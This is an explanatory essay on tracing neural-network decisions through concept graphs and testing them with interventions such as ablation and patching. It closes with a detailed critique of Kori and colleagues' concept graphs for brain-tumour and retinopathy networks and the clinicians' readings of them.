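# Tracing a neural network's decisions through a graph of its concepts, and testing the trace by intervention

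## Concepts, graphs and interventions

A concept graph summarises a trained neural network. Its nodes are concepts, meaning patterns in the network's internal activity that a person can name or recognise from examples, such as "wheel" or "tumour boundary". Its edges are arrows that show which concepts influence which others, and they never form a loop. An inference trail is a path through the graph from the input to a prediction. Researchers propose it as the steps the network took to reach that prediction.

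Concept graphs belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned and why they give the outputs they do. This research is needed because engineers design only the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers without anyone assigning them meanings. A doctor can compare a graph of a dozen labelled nodes with what she knows about tumours, but she can't do this with the raw numbers. A readable graph can still be wrong about the network, and checking it requires changing the network's internal activity and observing the effect on the output.

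### Layers, filters and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function (often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result on. If x is the input and f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation in layer l, then a⁽⁰⁾ = x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each later layer, and the last layer's values are the output. The numbers in a⁽ˡ⁾ are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. The activations depend on the input, but the weights are fixed after training.

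Many image classifiers use convolutional layers, whose units are filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes how well the patch at each position matches the filter. These results, arranged by position, form the filter's feature map. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Zeiler and Fergus looked inside such a network in 2014 and found that early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

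Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, gave names to individual filters. They used a version of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each filter, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 1% of its values. They then measured how much those regions overlapped with the regions that a separate vision model had labelled with each of 1,825 concepts, such as "tree", "snow" and "head". Each filter took the name of the concept with the greatest overlap, so a name in this kind of work means only the best fit among the available concepts. One filter was named "airplane", although the training labels covered only scenes, such as airfield and hangar. A threshold on that filter alone distinguished aircraft from other objects in a different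 image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. However, the overlap behind the name was only 9.0% of the combined area, and the published list includes matches from 4% upward.

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Instead of feature maps, they compute one list of activations per token at every layer. Researchers name a pattern in such a list by reading the passages where it is strong.

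### Why a concept is seldom a single unit

Many units in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, a 2025 analysis of image-and-text models, shows a neuron that responds strongly to squares and circles but only weakly to triangles. The mixtures are stranger in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

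The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The first neuron is nonzero for all three colours, so no single colour describes it. Projecting onto (1, 0) measures how much red is present, but pure green gives −1/2 instead of 0. A ReLU removes that error by setting negative values to 0. If red and green are both present, though, the measurement for red is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, as is the case for most features in a large model, but badly for common ones.

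Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that even features at right angles to each other, which don't overlap, produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. Several units can also represent the same concept. Bau and colleagues, for example, found several filters for "airplane" and several for "head".

For this reason, studies in this field rarely equate a concept with one unit. A concept may be a group of filters with similar weights, a cluster of activations (many image patches on which a layer's activity looks alike), or a direction. There is also a practical reason to work above the level of single neurons. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) point out in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that a network's weights are already a complete and technically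 correct causal model of the network, but that this model is useless as an explanation because people don't want to know what each neuron did.

### Sparse autoencoders

The common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. An encoder turns the activity h into a long list of feature values f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the activity as ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training uses recorded activity without labels. It rewards a close match between ĥ and h and penalises too many active features. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards, based on the inputs on which it is strongest.

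The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is what the features fail to capture. A concept graph made of features leaves this error out, though the network may be using it. Even a numerically small error can have large consequences. Harradon and colleagues, whose autoencoders for image networks predate the current language-model versions, therefore trained against two losses. One compared the rebuilt activity with the original, and the other, which they weighted much more heavily, compared the final classifications.

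An accurate label for a feature is weak evidence that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature can be described accurately and still play no part in the computation. They also report a control in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### What an edge claims

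*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes concept graphs as nodes for concepts with edges that depict relationships between them, but "relationships" is vague. Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2020) built a graph for two medical-imaging networks in *Abstracting Deep Neural Networks into Concept Graphs for Concept Level Interpretability*, and wrote of "active inference trails". *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) explains those trails as the flow of information that the network used in making a prediction. On this reading, edges represent influence, and an edge from A to B means that B would have been different if A had been different.

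The evidence behind an edge is often only a correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim says that A and B go together in the data. An interventional claim says that changing A changes B. A counterfactual claim says that, for this particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next level up. If A and B correlate, A may drive B, or something earlier in the network may drive both. A trail offered as the reason for one patient's diagnosis is a counterfactual claim, the highest level, so correlations are not enough to support it.

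In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every component adds its output to a shared running total that all later components read. Nearly every component can therefore influence every later one, so the wiring diagram has far too many edges to explain the network's decisions.

### Interventions

An intervention sets part of a network to a chosen value, whatever its inputs would have made it, and lets the rest of the computation run. The notation is do(...), also from Pearl: do(wheel := 0) means that the experimenter holds "wheel" at zero. In the graph, this cuts every edge that leads into "wheel" and leaves the edges out of it intact. The types differ in the value the experimenter puts in:

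- Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs.
- Patching replaces it with the value it had on a different input. Resample ablation is patching with the other input drawn at random.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example of patching. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation copied in. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change it.

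Patching also tests something narrower than ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the activations on the Colosseum prompt hold many facts, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component damages all of this information, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Mean ablation is also somewhat selective. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

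### A truck, a wheel and a road

A toy classifier shows how much hangs on these choices. It computes a truck score

y = 2 × wheel + 0 × road

and answers "truck" when y is above 1. Road has no influence at all. Now take ten photographs. Nine show trucks on roads, with wheel = 1 and road = 1, so y = 2. The tenth shows a boat in a harbour, with road = 0. Its porthole excites the wheel unit slightly, to 0.2, and so y = 0.4.

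Someone who relies only on observation will draw an edge from road to the score y. The average score is 2 with a road and 0.4 without one, and across the ten photographs road and wheel each have a correlation of exactly 1 with y. Mutual information, a more general measure of association, also fails to distinguish the two concepts, since it is 0.47 bits for each. No statistical analysis of these photographs can separate wheel from road, because every photograph contains either both or neither.

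Interventions separate them at once. Here is what happens to one of the truck photographs:

| Intervention | wheel | road | y | Change in y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | truck |
| Road set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | truck |
| Wheel set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | not truck |
| Wheel set to its mean | 0.92 | 1 | 1.84 | −0.16 | truck |
| Wheel patched from the boat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | not truck |

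Ablating the road concept has no effect, so its edge is removed. All three methods show that the wheel concept has an effect, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than ten. Mean ablation doesn't change the answer because most of the photographs contain wheels, so the average is close to the normal value. Patching in the wheel value from another truck would have changed nothing.

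Resample ablation and mean ablation can differ even when their average effects are equal. If the experimenter patches wheel from a random photograph, one draw in ten lowers y by 1.6 and the rest leave it unchanged. The average change is −0.16, the same as under mean ablation, but the answer flips in a tenth of the draws and never flips under mean ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for missing parts, distinguishes in general terms between inserting the average activation, as mean ablation does, and averaging the effects of inserting sampled activations, as resample ablation does.

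### States that no input produces

In the table's ten photographs, wheel is never exactly 0 or 0.92, and it is 0.2 only when there is no road. All three ablations of wheel therefore put the toy network into a state it never reaches by itself. This is harmless with a formula of two terms, but a real network has many layers downstream, and training shaped those layers only for the states that real inputs produce. Outside that range, an experimenter may learn little from their behaviour about how the network normally operates.

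Zero ablation is the most criticized method here, since zero is an arbitrary value for most components. *The Hydra Effect* says it typically takes activations outside their usual distribution, unless the network was trained with parts randomly switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise recommend patching between similar prompts, which tends to keep a model closer to its usual states. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in convolutional networks that classify small images, setting units to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their mean. A likely reason is that ReLU units often output zero anyway.

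Patching natural values into a network can still produce an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r, one input might put the network at (r, 0) relative to the centre and another at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the disc's edge. With enough patches, states also end up outside almost any other shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the shift away from natural states in practice and found it in three common techniques, including one that only replaces a layer's activity with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction.

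If the later layers don't respond to the direction of the shift, just as the truck score doesn't respond to road, the conclusion still holds. The shift does harm when it activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs and that pathway produces the expected answer. The experiment then appears to succeed, although it has found a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens. They planted such pathways, silent on every test prompt, in four language models so that they could tell which interventions depended on them. They then trained a search procedure to find a direction whose replacement flips the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways worked through visibly abnormal unit activity, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100% of the search's successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and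 Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that most plausibly carried the real signal. Their detector is also unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. On this evidence, plain patching is mostly safe, but interventions found by an optimiser deserve suspicion.

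### What a trail has to show

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, and faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. A trail from "tumour core" to "tumour" is plausible whatever the network computes. People are poor at noticing when a plausible explanation is unfaithful. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the important parts of an image, systematically assumed that highlighted regions caused the model's decision when the model did not rely on them.

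For a concept graph, faithfulness breaks down into three questions, and a graph can pass one and fail the others:

1. Do the nodes stand for what their labels say?
2. Do the edges carry influence, or only correlation?
3. Does the trail account for the output?

The third can be tested fairly directly. The trail is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives when everything else is ablated. Bau and colleagues ran both tests on sets of filters, which are not yet trails but show the logic. Their network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Setting the 20 most important of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer to zero reduced accuracy to 53.5%. With only those 20 left and the other 492 set to zero, accuracy was 77.7%. The same pattern held on average across all 365 scene types.

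Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component that fires only if A and B are both active. Removing A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a damaged run does not bring the behaviour back. If either A or B is enough, removing A alone changes nothing, because B still produces the behaviour.

Removing *any* 20 parts of a network will probably reduce its performance a little, so the test needs random trails of the same size as a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) includes such a baseline in its definition of necessity for circuits, which are sets of model components that researchers hold responsible for a task. Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random set with the same number and types of components, minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, all divided by the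 intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 80% after ablating the random set and 30% after ablating the circuit, necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or about 0.56. A sufficient trail should preserve the prediction better than random trails do.

Even a trail that beats the random ones may explain little about the particular prediction. Across six tasks and five language models, Li and Subramani found that most circuits of whole components passed the necessity test. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did (5.4 points under a second method of finding circuits). The components mattered for the task largely because they mattered for tasks in general. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, but they had few neurons in common from one example of a task to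 the next.

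## A concept graph of two medical-imaging networks, read by clinicians

Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs*, turned two trained networks into concept graphs and asked a radiologist and an ophthalmologist to comment on paths through them. One network outlines tumours in brain scans, and the other grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The paper, first posted in August 2020, also goes by the title *Abstracting Deep Neural Networks into Concept Graphs for Concept Level Interpretability*. Harradon and colleagues had already built a Bayesian causal model of a network's concepts two years earlier, using concepts extracted with autoencoders. Kori and colleagues added a method in which they cluster the network's filters, link the clusters, and read the paths between them as the network's steps.

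Kori and colleagues wanted to extract concepts from the trained network itself. They rejected the alternative of building a transparent model by hand. For diabetic eye disease, this could be a small Bayesian network whose nodes are findings such as exudates (deposits that leak from damaged vessels) and haemorrhages. Such a model rarely performs as well as a deep network, and it needs images in which someone has marked every finding. Some earlier concept methods required a user to supply example images of each concept. Others cut images into pieces automatically, with no assurance that the pieces would match anatomy.

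### The two networks

The brain-tumour network is a U-Net, a common design for segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image). It compresses the image over a series of layers and then expands it again, with shortcuts that copy the activity of early layers directly to late ones. Kori and colleagues trained it on BraTS, a collection of nearly 300 brain MRI volumes in which experts had marked the tumour core, the "enhancing" tumour (the part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent) and the surrounding swelling (oedema).

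They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. On 48 volumes held back from training, the U-Net scored 0.788 for the whole tumour, 0.743 for the core and 0.649 for the enhancing part. If the true and predicted regions each cover 100 pixels, a score of 0.649 means they share about 65 pixels. Kori and colleagues say they weren't aiming for the best possible accuracy.

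The second network is a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. It grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). The data came from APTOS, a set of around 5,500 retina photographs. The network reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on the validation images. Kappa measures agreement with the reference grades, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

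### Grouping filters by their weights

A filter in a convolutional layer takes every feature map from the previous layer as input and has a separate small kernel of weights for each map. In slides with the same title, Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2021) show an early U-Net layer of 64 filters. Each filter has a 3×3 kernel for each of 16 incoming maps, or 144 weights in total.

The method first averages these kernels into one:

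w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_C) / C

Here w_c is the kernel for incoming map c, and C is the number of maps. This reduces the 144 weights to nine. (The paper's text describes an average over output channels, but its formula averages over input channels, which is the only version that leaves one kernel per filter.) Kori and colleagues then add information about each weight's position in the kernel, to amplify the difference between symmetric kernels. Hierarchical clustering then merges the most similar filters into groups until the groups are farther apart than a set distance. Each group is a candidate concept. No step so far uses images, which is why Kori and colleagues describe their explanations as independent of the input.

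The paper justifies its distance measure by citing a finding that distances between *activations* in a network's final layers track how similar two images look to people. But it clusters by distances between averaged *weights*, a different quantity.

The averaging also discards the information about which map a filter reads. Suppose that a layer receives two maps, one bright wherever there is brain tissue and one bright wherever there is tumour. Four filters, with kernels of three weights in a row, might look like this:

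| Filter | Kernel for the brain map | Kernel for the tumour map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| D | (−1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Filter A finds the left edge of the brain, and filter B finds the left edge of the tumour. The full filters are a distance of 4 apart, but their averages and position information are identical, so the clustering merges them at any threshold. It also groups filters C and D, which do opposite things.

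A trained network is unlikely to have exact ties like these, but it may well have near-ties. If the weights vary independently around zero, averaging over 16 maps shrinks their spread to a quarter, and over 256 maps to a sixteenth, so most kernels end up close together near zero. The loss is worst for 1×1 filters, which are common in a ResNet50, because each one averages to a single number.

Some of the published concepts look as if clustering merged separate concepts. Of the twelve U-Net clusters that Kori and colleagues list, two combine the boundary of the brain with the boundary of the tumour core. In the ResNet50, one cluster covers both the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and blood vessels. Single filters that respond to several things would produce the same mixed labels, so the list doesn't show which explanation is right.

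The clusters are also loose. Kori and colleagues report the silhouette score, which compares a filter's average distance a to the members of its own cluster with its average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.241 in the U-Net and 0.2 in the ResNet50. A filter with a score of 0.241 is about three-quarters as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster. Kori and colleagues call the clusters "weak but significant", though they report no significance test. According to their slides, they used the same score to choose the number of clusters, which would inflate these averages somewhat.

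### Heat maps for the clusters

People can name a cluster of filters only after seeing what it responds to. To make this visible, Kori and colleagues modified Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 to show which regions of an image support a network's output.

Ordinary Grad-CAM starts from the score y of one class and the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of one layer. For each map, it computes the gradient of y at every position, which is how fast y would rise if the activity at that position increased slightly. The average of these gradients is the map's importance, β. The heat map is then

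ReLU(β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …)

With β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = −0.25, a position where A₁ = 2 and A₂ = 1 gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and is highlighted. A position where A₁ = 0 and A₂ = 2 gets −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

In the modified version, Kori and colleagues cut the network off after the layer l that contains the cluster and set the weights of all other filters in that layer to zero. They replace the class score with the cluster's average activity:

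y_p = the average of Φ_{l,k}(x) over all positions and over all filters k in cluster p

Here Φ_{l,k}(x) is the feature map of filter k for image x. The rest follows Grad-CAM, applied to the maps of the layer before:

β_m = the average over positions of ∂y_p / ∂Φ_{l−1,m}(x)

CAM_p = ReLU(β₁Φ_{l−1,1}(x) + β₂Φ_{l−1,2}(x) + …)

A standard Grad-CAM map shows which parts of an image influence a prediction. With this change, the map shows only where a cluster gets its input, so it would look the same even if no later layer used the cluster's output.

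The heat map can also miss what a cluster detects. The importance β_m is proportional to how much the cluster's average activity would rise if map m became slightly brighter everywhere. For a pure edge detector such as (−2, 0, 2), this brightening has no effect except at the image's border, because it leaves the difference between the two sides of an edge unchanged. The detector's heat map is therefore blank, however strongly it responds to edges. Kori and colleagues describe one cluster in each network as not capturing any input region, but a blank map is weak evidence for that.

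They named the other clusters by looking at the highlighted regions, using a brain atlas for the MRI scans. In the U-Net, they gave clusters in layers 3 and 5 names such as "concave edges" and "interior key points". Clusters in layers 13 to 17 mostly followed the boundaries of the brain or the tumour, and those in layers 19 and 21 covered the whole tumour's boundary and the core. The ResNet50's clusters ranged from the edges of the eye through blood vessels to exudates. Three of its twelve listed clusters highlight yellow or pale yellow areas that the authors say "may be" hard exudates, which are yellowish.

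A heat map shows a location, and the label is an interpretation of it. Kori and colleagues laid their brain maps over FLAIR images, which are MRI scans in which tumour-related swelling looks bright. A cluster that responds to any border between bright and dark tissue would highlight the tumour's boundary on these scans and be labelled "tumour boundary". Scans with other bright abnormalities, such as old strokes, would help to distinguish such a cluster from one that responds specifically to tumour boundaries.

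### Two checks on the clusters

Kori and colleagues first checked consistency by displaying heat maps for several images side by side, for two clusters from each network. They found the maps similar wherever the tumour or the optic disc was. This is reasonable evidence that the clusters don't just respond to a fixed part of the frame. However, they compared the maps by eye, and a detector of bright borders would also pass this test.

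The second check tested robustness. Kori and colleagues assumed that the filters of one concept are random draws from a common Gaussian distribution. For each weight, they took the mean and the spread across the filters in a cluster, drew new values from a Gaussian with that mean and spread, replaced the whole cluster with the new filters and recomputed its heat map. (Their printed formula for the spread gives the average deviation from the mean, which is always zero. They presumably meant the standard deviation.) The new maps looked like the originals in every draw. When they drew the weights from a uniform distribution over the cluster's weights, or from a Gaussian fitted to the whole layer, the maps varied from draw to draw and no longer showed the same concept.

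This check is easier to pass than it sounds. The heat map starts from the cluster's average activity. If we ignore the ReLU, that average depends only on the cluster's average filter, which barely changes when new filters are drawn around the old means. Twenty filters picked at random from the layer would therefore also pass if their replacements were drawn from a Gaussian with those filters' means. The whole-layer Gaussian fails because it has different means. Kori and colleagues don't report a control with random groups of the same size, which they would need to show that the clusters are special.

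### The rule for edges

Whether the graph has an edge from cluster i in layer p to cluster j in a later layer q depends on two interventions. In the first, Kori and colleagues set the weights of every cluster in layer p except i to zero and record the feature maps of layer q. They write this as do(C₋ᵢᵖ = 0), where −i stands for "all clusters except i". In the second, they do the same and also zero every cluster in layer q except j. The edge exists if

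NMI(Q, P) > T

P is the distribution of the feature maps under the first intervention, Q the distribution under the second, and T a threshold. NMI is normalised mutual information, which measures how much information two quantities share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Kori and colleagues call P "pre-interventional" and Q "post-interventional", though both involve an intervention, because the names refer only to layer q. The idea is that if Q keeps most of the information in P, then most of what cluster i sends to layer q arrives at cluster j.

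The formula presumably compares P and Q across the whole of layer q, since the accompanying text describes P as the information that flows from i to *all* concepts in that layer. The notation, however, suggests that P and Q describe only the feature maps of cluster j. In that case P and Q would be identical and every edge would pass, because filters in the same layer don't feed each other, so switching off j's neighbours can't change j's own maps.

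On that reading, the score is biased towards large clusters. Suppose layer q has four filters and that, when only cluster i is on, each carries one independent bit about the image. P then holds 4 bits. If cluster j contains three of the filters, Q holds 3 bits and shares all of them with P. Dividing the shared information by the average of the two totals gives 3/3.5, or about 0.86. A cluster with a single filter scores 1/2.5, or 0.4. With T at 0.5, only the large cluster gets an edge, although cluster i influences all four filters equally.

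A second problem is that the rule can attribute cluster j's response to cluster i when the response came through a shortcut. Cluster i is switched on in both P and Q, so the rule never compares the network with and without i. In a plain chain of layers this would be acceptable, because i is the only part of layer p still working, and anything that varies in layer q from image to image must have come through it. But in a U-Net, activity from early layers can reach layer q without passing through layer p. Both networks here also have residual connections, which carry activity around a block of layers. A third run with all of layer p switched off would show whether j responds through such a shortcut.

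Even without shortcuts, the rule measures only what cluster i can pass on *alone*, with the rest of its layer off. This is different from whether the prediction needs cluster i, and the two can disagree in both directions. Let i and h be clusters in the earlier layer with values of 0 or 1, and suppose that

j = ReLU(i + h − 1)

so that j, like the component in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, is active only if both are. With either cluster off, j is 0 for every image, so the rule finds no edge from the other, although j needs both.

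Now suppose instead that

j = ReLU(i − h)

and that i and h always have the same value on real images. In the intact network, j is always 0 and affects nothing. With h off, however, j equals i, and the rule draws an edge. The graph would then contain a connection that the network never uses.

### The trails

A graph with five layers of four clusters each, and every possible edge, has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible trails. Kori and colleagues show one trail for each of three tumour regions and three grades of retinopathy, but they don't say how they chose these trails.

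In the published trails below, soft exudates are pale, fluffy patches on the retina, and the optic cup is the hollow in the middle of the optic disc.

| Prediction | Concepts, from input to output |
|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | concave edges → white matter → tumour boundary → lateral brain boundary → inferior tumour boundary |
| Oedema | concave edges → white matter → brain and tumour boundary → lateral brain boundary → lateral tumour boundary and mid-brain |
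| Tumour core | concave edges → white matter → brain and tumour boundary → tumour core |
| Severe retinopathy | optic cup or hard exudates → hard exudates → blood vessels and soft exudates → blood vessels and soft exudates → dot-blot haemorrhages or laser scars |
| Moderate retinopathy | soft exudates and optic cup → hard exudates → all blood vessels → optic disc and blood vessels → blood vessels (eroded, inverted) → dark spots |
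| Proliferative retinopathy | pale areas and macula → hard exudates → all blood vessels and key points → optic disc and blood vessels → laser scars and blot haemorrhages → dark spots |

Kori and colleagues describe the network's attention as starting at the outer edges of the brain, moving to the white and grey matter, then to the tumour's boundary, and ending inside the tumour. The trail for the tumour core fits this description, but their main example, the trail for enhancing tumour, does not fit it well. It reaches the tumour's boundary at the third step, returns to the edge of the brain at the fourth, and ends back on the tumour's boundary.

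The trails for enhancing tumour and oedema are also nearly the same. Both begin with concave edges and white matter, and both have the lateral brain boundary as their fourth concept. A doctor who wanted to know why the network had labelled a patch as enhancing tumour and not as oedema would have to rely almost entirely on the last step, where the labels are "inferior tumour boundary" and "lateral tumour boundary and mid-brain". These differ mainly in which side of the tumour they refer to.

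A brain trail also gives little information about an individual patient. In the figures, each row shows the same trail on a different scan. The heat maps change and can show where a cluster responded in that scan, but the concepts, their order and the arrows between them stay the same. The final arrow, from the last concept to the prediction, has even less support, because the paper defines its edge rule only for pairs of concepts.

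Kori and colleagues write that the graph is "not intended to be complete, only representative", because the user chooses which layers to include and a different choice would give different trails. Elsewhere they make the much stronger claim that it is an "equivalent" graphical structure for the network.

### What the clinicians said

The radiologist, Ravikanth Balaji, noted that in the brain trails the model's attention moved from the sides of the brain towards the middle and from "anterior to superior". He said the model took a hierarchical approach, in line with how a radiologist thinks. He also saw a practical use, since a clear outline of the tumour helps neurosurgeons avoid healthy tissue when they take a biopsy or remove the tumour.

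But he added that a neuroradiologist sees a glioma (the type of brain tumour in these scans) in a FLAIR image immediately, and that in general this perception can't be broken down into steps like those in the trails. If so, the trail may resemble how a radiologist would explain or teach a diagnosis more than how one makes it. He still expected that pictures of concepts focused on the tumour's boundary and core would increase confidence and trust in the model.

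Feedback from the ophthalmologist, Devika Joshi, on the trail for severe retinopathy led to the identification of hard and soft exudates, dot-blot haemorrhages (small bleeds in the retina), the optic cup and laser scars. Kori and colleagues find it interesting that the network had learned features that ophthalmologists look for without being trained on them. This is a fair observation about the clusters, within the limits of the heat maps, but it isn't evidence for or against the arrows between them.

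Only one expert read the trails for each disease, so there is no way to know whether a second radiologist would have read them the same way. Kori and colleagues also don't mention showing either doctor any trails except those their method produced.

### Was a trail ever tested against the output?

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a value for T, which controls how selective the graph is. With T close to 0, nearly every path from input to output counts as a trail, and finding a medically sensible one among a thousand would not be surprising.

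The accompanying software, BioExp, doesn't settle the question. Its concept-graph module uses 0.5 as the distance threshold for clustering. The module's rule for edges differs from the paper's and doesn't use mutual information. It zeroes the earlier cluster, runs up to 500 images through the network and takes the overall size of the later cluster's feature maps as the strength of the edge.

That measure can rank edges backwards. Suppose that turning off the earlier cluster reduces one later cluster's activity from 10 to 9 and another's from 2 to 0. The first gets a link of 9 and the second a link of 0, even though the second depends completely on the earlier cluster and the first barely does. Subtracting the activity with the cluster off from the activity of the intact network would fix the problem, but the module doesn't do this. BioExp's documentation also lists a module named "causal",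 where one might expect the published rule, but it documents no functions under that name.

Another part of BioExp comes closer to a real test because it measures the effect on the network's output. It zeroes two clusters together and records how far a score such as Dice falls, by default on a single image. The joint fall alone doesn't identify an edge. Suppose removing cluster A lowers the score by 0.2 and removing cluster B lowers it by 0.3. If A acts only through B, removing both should lower it by 0.3, because removing A makes no further difference once B is gone. If they act separately, removing both should lower it by around 0.5. The module also computes the single falls, as the entries where A and B are the same cluster, so a user could make this comparison, but the module outputs only the raw numbers.

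BioExp also includes code for a baseline. For a given cluster, it can zero an equal number of other filters chosen at random from the same layer, and repeat this ten times. If removing the cluster hurts the output more than removing the random filters does, the cluster matters for the prediction. The function does not run on clusters that fill more than half of their layer, since too few other filters remain. The paper reports no results from either of these modules, and neither tests a whole trail.

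Kori and colleagues evidently knew of the gap, since their 2021 slides list "trail importance estimation" as future work. In the project's feature list, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *bioexp* page, "Causal Graph" is ticked but "Counterfactuals on Visual Trails" is not. Kori later moved to interventions on a substitute model, with a method called GLANCE.

The missing experiment is to remove every cluster on the enhancing-tumour trail, measure the Dice score on the 48 held-out volumes, and compare the drop with that from removing random trails that have as many filters in each layer. This would take fairly little compute. A second run that keeps only the trail would test whether it is sufficient. Since the enhancing-tumour and oedema trails overlap so much, it would also be worth checking whether removing one harms segmentation of the other region just as badly.

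### What an expert can tell from a trail

The radiologist's reading of a trail can't be evidence that the trail accounts for the network's output. If someone overwrote every layer after the trail's last cluster with random numbers, the network's predictions would become useless. But the clusters, their heat maps and the edges between them would stay the same, because the method computes them all from the earlier layers. The radiologist would see the same trail and could truthfully make the same comments.

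His comment about hierarchy is weak evidence even for the graph's edges. A trail always runs from shallow layers to deep ones, and filters tend to detect more complex patterns in deeper layers. Picking one cluster at random from each layer would therefore usually give a sequence that starts with edges in the image and ends with something like a tumour. To learn whether the graph's edges add anything, one would have to mix random trails with real ones and see whether a radiologist who doesn't know which is which prefers the real ones. This would still test only plausibility, but the real trails could fail it.

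Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users misread saliency maps, and Shi and colleagues describe a control in which barely trained autoencoders scored well. Both results are reasons not to assume that a plausible explanation is faithful. Neither concerns clinicians reading concept graphs, so the size of the problem here is unknown. Still, Grad-CAM pictures are a kind of saliency map, and the radiologist expected such pictures to raise trust in the model. If they do, they will raise it as much for a network that ignores the highlighted concepts as for one that uses them.

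Doctors are well placed to answer other questions. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, note that gastroenterologists can give valuable feedback on models that find polyps and tumours. A specialist can say whether a label fits the highlighted tissue, whether the concept matters for a diagnosis, and whether seeing it would help in patient care, and can also notice a concept that shouldn't be there.

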